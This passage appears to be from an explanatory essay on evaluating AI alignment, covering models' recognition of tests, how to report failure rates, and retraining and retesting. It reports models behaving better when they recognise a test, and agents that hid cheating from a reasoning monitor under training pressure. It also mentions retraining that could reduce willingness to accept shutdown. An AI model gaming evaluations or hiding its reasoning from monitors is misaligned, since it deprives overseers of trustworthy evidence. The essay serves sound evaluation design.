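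More trials don't help if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. The models had a 76% to 89% chance of rating a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's range, newer models did better.

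Some of that success may have come from an easy clue, the type of session. Coding and other agent sessions made up 44% of the real records but only 24% of the tests, so a model that labelled every ordinary chat a test would score about 0.60. The scores also measure only what models can recognise when asked, not how often a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested, or whether it then behaves differently.

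The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which altering a model's internal signals of test recognition changed its safety-related behaviour. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues (2026) found little change in behaviour when reasoning models stated that they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats detecting a test and acting differently because of it as separate questions. The best current evidence shows that leading models can often recognise tests, but it doesn't give a single figure for how much this inflates their results.

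Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 uses but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be one in 5,000, however many trials the evaluator runs. If it recognises all of them, the evaluation will find no misbehaviour. One outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

Oregon's law candidates also know when a supervisor is assessing them. This affects the assessment of honesty and diligence more than that of skill, because a candidate who can't negotiate still can't while being watched. For a model, the nearest equivalent of an unannounced check on a candidate's files is to compare its rate of misbehaviour in testing with its rate in real use after release. Before release, deployment simulation may help, because most of what the model reads comes from a real conversation.

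### Which failure rate to report

Two models can have the same average rate of misbehaviour but differ in ways that matter. For example, model A might have a 0.1% chance of misbehaving on every request, while model B always misbehaves on one request in 1,000 and never on the rest.

| Figure | Model A | Model B | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | How many incidents to expect and prepare for |
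| Worst request | 0.1% | 100% | Whether someone could trigger the behaviour reliably |
| Share of requests that fail more than half the time | 0% | 0.1% | Whether fixing a few kinds of request would be enough |
| Any failure in 1,000 random requests | 63% | 63% | Whether to release a model if one failure would be intolerable |

Model B may be easier to fix, because the developer can find and block the bad requests. Until then, it is more dangerous if someone is looking for those requests. The worst case is the least stable of these figures, because it depends on one request and tends to rise as requests are added to the test. It means little unless the evaluator also reports how many requests the test included.

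A rule that fails a model for any bad act in k trials has a different weakness, which is that a developer can make the test easier to pass by running fewer trials. Either model would pass a test of 100 trials 90% of the time, but a test of 3,000 only 5% of the time. The rule therefore needs a minimum number of trials, based on how widely people will use the model and how much harm one failure could do. None of the four figures reflects severity, so evaluators should report serious and minor misbehaviour separately.

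### Retraining a model and testing it again

When a model fails an alignment evaluation, its developer will usually retrain it and run the test again. If the new training includes the failed test cases, this is worse than letting a person retake an exam with the same questions. People who retake an exam seldom know which of their answers were wrong, but this retraining gives the model that information. It is more like letting an Oregon candidate revise a failed memo by following the grader's comments and then resubmit it.

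A higher score could mean that the model has become safer, or only that it has learned to avoid what the test detects. Schwarzer and Niekum faced this problem in a game where a model had to keep a password secret. Their score checked only the first word of the reply, so a trained model could have passed by revealing the password later. They also read longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies, 170 times after the first word, while the trained model never did. This is good evidence of a real improvement because the training had not used the longer replies.

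The risk is greater when the test becomes part of training. Vaid cites an experiment in which developers penalised agents whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it. A developer who retrains a model until the monitor finds nothing may therefore lose the monitor as a source of evidence.

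Repeated rounds also give a model more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 uses, retraining doesn't help, and the test requires 1,000 clean trials. The model has a 37% chance of passing each round and a 75% chance of passing at least one of three. Requiring about 4,100 clean trials in each round would keep the chance of passing at least one below 5%. This is like raising an exam's pass mark to allow for retakes, but without the concern about fairness to candidates.

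Developers should keep some test cases out of training, use new ones after each failure and report every round, including the failed ones. They should also rerun tests the model previously passed, because retraining changes the whole model and could make it more honest about its mistakes but less willing to accept shutdown.
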